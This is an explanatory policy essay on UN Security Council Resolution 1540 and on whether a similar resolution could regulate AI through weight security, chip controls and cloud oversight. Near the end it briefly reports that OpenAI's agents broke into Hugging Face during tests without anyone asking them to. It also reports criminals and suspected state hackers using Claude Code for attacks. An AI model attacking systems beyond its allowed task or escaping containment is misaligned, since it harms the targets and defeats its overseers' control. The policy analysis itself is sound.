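All 15 Council members sit on the committee and decide by consensus. Its current mandate, from Resolution 2663 of November 2022, runs until 30 November 2032. States' obligations have no end date, so they would remain in force even if a permanent member vetoed the mandate's next renewal.

A group of experts helps the committee by studying national reports and recording each country's laws in a standard table. According to the Stimson Center, the experts may not directly advise a particular government on how best to carry out its duties. The committee puts countries that ask for help in touch with possible donors. Its delegations have visited states, including three permanent members, but only by invitation, and they have no right to enter a site. The resolution lists no penalties, and the British representative said in the 2004 debate that any enforcement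 would need a new Council decision.

Most states have complied on paper. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent a first report and 157 had named an official as a point of contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The other eight had sent no report, almost 22 years after the resolution asked for one within six months. Far fewer states have gone beyond the first report, with 47 submitting voluntary action plans by the Stimson Center's count. The center also describes a survey that reached the contacts of 105 states and got 34 replies, many from officials who found reporting difficult.

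These numbers measure documentation rather than enforcement. A government can report a law against trafficking in nerve agents without showing that its customs officers could recognise one. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures, but each state decides what that means. The committee must finish its next comprehensive review by December 2027. That review will give a better picture of the laws but will still rely largely on what governments disclose.

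The permanent members also disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. Any Council member can stop an expert's proposal by objecting to it. The United States wants less of this oversight, while Russia wants the experts to work under the committee's strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The expert group should have nine members but had only six in March 2026.

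In 2026 the 1540 committee also lost its chair in the deadlock over Iran. The United States apparently worsened the deadlock by opposing Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti, according to Security Council Report. In August the ten elected members and the five due to join them in 2027 publicly appealed for flexibility (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The 1540 committee continued some of its work. The United Kingdom, its usual vice-chair, submitted a programme for the year, and no member objected.

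### When someone uses AI to seek such a weapon

In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo metro. Suppose a similar group now asked an AI model how to make a nerve agent. Resolution 1540 would already cover the group, because its ban on developing chemical weapons applies whatever tools people use. Every state should have laws that let police arrest the members for the attempt and anyone who knowingly paid for it.

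It is harder to say whether the company that built the model is an accomplice, because criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know about the crime, and a chatbot's developer normally wouldn't. The resolution doesn't require governments to make AI companies test their models for dangerous knowledge, refuse suspicious requests or report the users who make them.

Researchers disagree about whether the resolution covers the AI itself. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an autonomous AI system counts as a "means of delivery" if it was designed to deliver one of these weapons. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, replies that AI only improves delivery systems and is not itself a delivery system. She also says AI can't be among the "related materials" that states must control, because governments have always understood these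 as things like toxins and specialised equipment.

The definitions in *UN Resolution 1540 (2004)* partly support each of them. Means of delivery include unmanned systems "specially designed for such use", so a drone built to spray nerve agent counts, whether a person or an AI program steers it, but a general-purpose chatbot does not. However, related materials include technology as well as physical goods, if a treaty or a national control list covers it. A government that put software for designing pathogens on its list could arguably bring that software under the resolution without a new Security Council vote. Nicolini's reading is right for general-purpose models but probably too strict for specialised ones.

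Both authors see a gap around ordinary dual-use AI, which has civilian and harmful uses, and want the Council to close it. The case for doing so has become stronger since Punzi wrote. She cites OpenAI's late 2023 assessment that its models posed a low risk of helping people create these weapons. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution. Punzi is much less convincing when she suggests that generative AI might itself be a weapon of mass destruction because it can spread disinformation. Propaganda can do serious damage, but a category that includes both fake videos and nuclear bombs would be too broad to enforce.

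Nicolini proposes that the Council either amend Resolution 1540 or write a new resolution on AI and other emerging technologies. Governments already know how to apply Resolution 1540, but she warns that amending it might stretch it beyond its purpose. A new resolution would fit the problem better but might take years to negotiate. It still seems safer, because trying to amend 1540 would give Russia a chance to demand tighter limits on the experts.

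### An AI resolution on the same pattern

A new resolution could copy the structure of Resolution 1540 fairly closely:

| Clause | What states would have to do | Who would check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Ban the use of AI to prepare mass-casualty attacks, and the training of very large models without a licence | Each state's police, prosecutors and courts |
| Security of model weights | Make developers protect their models against theft | A national regulator, or auditors it approves |
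| Chip export controls | License the sale, resale and transit of AI chips, and check the final buyer | Customs and export licensing officers |
| Reporting | Describe these laws and how the state enforces them | A committee of all 15 Council members |

The criminal clause would be harder to write than it was in 2004. Private people have no legitimate reason to own a nuclear bomb, so the Council could tell states to forbid it. AI models have many legitimate uses, so the clause would have to ban particular uses or unlicensed training. Most countries already punish murder and hacking whatever tools are used, so the main change would be requiring a licence for training. A UN committee could read the resulting laws but would have trouble finding out whether prosecutors used them.

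Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are much harder to account for than uranium. A careful stock-take may show that nuclear material is missing after a theft, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original file in place. A regulator would therefore have to examine the company's defences, such as who can access the servers and whether large files can be copied from them unnoticed. The clause would also be useless for open-weight models, which anyone can download. China would probably insist that governments remain free to allow these models, since some of its leading companies release them.

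The clause on chip controls is the most promising, because chips are physical objects that cross borders. Resolution 1540 already requires export controls that cover transit, re-export, financing and the final user, so customs services know how to apply them. The committee's experts could also compare trade records, much as Epoch AI did with China's and Malaysia's. They could ask governments to explain any gaps, but could not physically inspect shipments.

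China would worry that such a clause would put the UN's authority behind American export restrictions. In 2004 its ambassador stressed that developing countries must be able to share dual-use technology for peaceful purposes. A compromise might restrict only sales that the buyer's own government had not approved. This would help against smugglers and criminal groups while leaving China free to approve purchases by its own companies.

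A small group may not need to buy chips, since it can rent computing power over the internet. Nicolini suggests that states should control access to the cloud services people use to train models. Providers would then have to identify their customers and ask about unusually large jobs. The same national regulator could check the providers, but a group running an existing model on a few rented chips would look much like any other customer.

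The experience of Resolution 1540 suggests that many governments would report late and some would never report. Late reports would be a bigger problem for AI, because a description of last year's rules may not cover this year's models. The reports would still be useful to smaller countries that wanted a law to copy.

The people checking these clauses would not be international inspectors. New Zealand's ambassador said in the 2004 debate that full verification is very hard to set up under a Council resolution, and he wanted governments to start negotiating treaties for that purpose.

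### AI companies as non-state actors

The most powerful AI developers are private companies, so a resolution on non-state actors might seem to address the central problem. Resolution 1540 was partly about companies from the start. The Stimson Center describes concern at the time about manufacturers, shippers and brokers that supplied weapons programmes.

But the resolution's non-state actors are only "those not authorized by the State", as the American representative put it in the 2004 debate. A drug company with a permit to handle a dangerous toxin is clearly authorised. The status of an AI company in a country with no licensing law is unclear, because nobody has authorised or forbidden its training runs. If its government says that anything legal is authorised, the company falls outside the definition.

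The AI resolution could avoid this by requiring each state to regulate every developer on its territory, whether or not the developer counts as a non-state actor. The United States and China would then have a binding duty to regulate companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both might find this easier to accept than an inspectorate, since each government would write its own rules and no foreign official would enter a data centre. It would also suit China's view that countries should govern AI according to their own conditions. The Trump administration might still refuse, because it would have to promise regulation that it doesn't want at home.

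Each country would also judge its own performance. Suppose thieves copied the weights of a leading American model, and China argued in the committee that American security rules were too weak. The United States could answer that its rules were appropriate and that theft was already a crime. The committee works by consensus, so it could not criticise the United States without American agreement, and China would have the same protection. Neither would need to cast a veto unless somebody took the complaint to the full Council.

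The duty could still have some influence inside each country. An American senator who wanted stricter rules could point out that the United States had voted for them, and foreign governments could ask why the American report left something out. But the Council cannot make Congress pass a law. Brazil raised this problem in 2004, when it asked the sponsors to respect the independence of national legislatures.

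Governments can also agree to check each other. In 2017 officials from Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan met in Dushanbe to review how they were carrying out Resolution 1540. American and Chinese regulators could do the same for AI security, beginning with rules they can discuss without revealing trade secrets. They would probably learn more from questioning each other than from written reports. However, either side could end the arrangement at any time.

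### Should the Council make laws for every country?

India and Pakistan objected to Resolution 1540 because it let the Council's 15 members make rules for all of the UN's then 191 members. India supported the resolution's aim, but Nambiar (2004) warned in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter does not give it. India would not accept outside standards on matters for its Parliament if those standards conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

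Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, thought states should improve the existing treaties through negotiation among equals. He said a body where five nuclear powers have a veto was not the best one to oversee non-proliferation. He also argued that terrorists were not about to get these weapons, so there was no threat to the peace under Article 39 and no basis for using Chapter VII.

Matthew Happold concluded in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers with Resolution 1373, because Chapter VII lets it respond to specific situations but not lay down general rules of unlimited duration. Stefan Talmon argued in 2005 that the Council can legislate, but only within limits. The Charter's text supports Talmon's view, since Article 39 does not say that a threat must come from one country. Happold's worry is still reasonable, because a Council that can call any general danger a threat to the peace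 could make law on almost anything.

The sponsors mainly replied that a treaty would take too long. The British representative said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that nobody knew how long treaty talks would last or whether they would succeed. France added that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own laws and penalties. Algeria agreed that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted the resolution as an exception and asked for a treaty to follow.

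Pakistan eventually voted for the resolution. *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, by Pakistan's mission to the UN, still maintains that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", but says that three revisions made the text acceptable. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. Both governments disputed the Council's right to demand such laws but adopted them anyway, probably for their own reasons.

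An AI resolution would have a weaker claim to the same exception. In 2004 the Council was extending treaty rules that most states had already accepted for themselves, whereas for AI it would have to create new rules and impose them. The sponsors could argue more strongly that the matter is urgent, though, because AI changes much faster than diplomats negotiate treaties.

The Council could meet some of the objections by letting the AI rules expire after a set period, for example five years, to give governments time to write a treaty. A permanent member could then end the rules by vetoing their renewal. Without an expiry date, though, a temporary measure can become permanent. New Zealand called Resolution 1540 a stopgap, but the resolution is still in force. The General Assembly adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005, but no treaty has replaced the resolution as a whole.

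Including more countries in the drafting would also help. If the United States and China spent five months settling an AI text and gave everyone else a few weeks, countries such as India and Brazil would have good reason to object again.

### Which harms could this approach prevent?

Criminal gangs are the clearest target. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms. A resolution could require every country to criminalise such attacks and help foreign police investigate them. This would help most where the law is weak, and much less where officials protect the hackers.

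OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and no criminal planned it. A law against *using* AI for an attack would probably not apply, since nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack. A clause requiring states to regulate how companies contain their models during tests would fit better, but American regulators would enforce it, and they could write such a rule without the Council.

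The resolution would not cover states' own operations. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. If Anthropic was right, the resolution would not apply to them. If they were independent, the resolution would require China to prosecute them, but China would decide whether it had done enough. Akram raised a similar difficulty with weapons in 2004, when he said that states often use non-state actors as instruments of proliferation.

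Nicolini's main example comes from Libya, where a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have chosen and attacked targets in 2020 without human control. The claim is still disputed. She describes the users as a non-state militia, but Turkey was arming the side that the UN recognised as Libya's government, so the users may well have been acting under a state's authority. Resolution 1540 did not cover the drones because they carried ordinary explosives. A UN arms embargo had applied to Libya since 2011, but several governments sent weapons there anyway. A new rule on AI would have depended on those same governments for enforcement.
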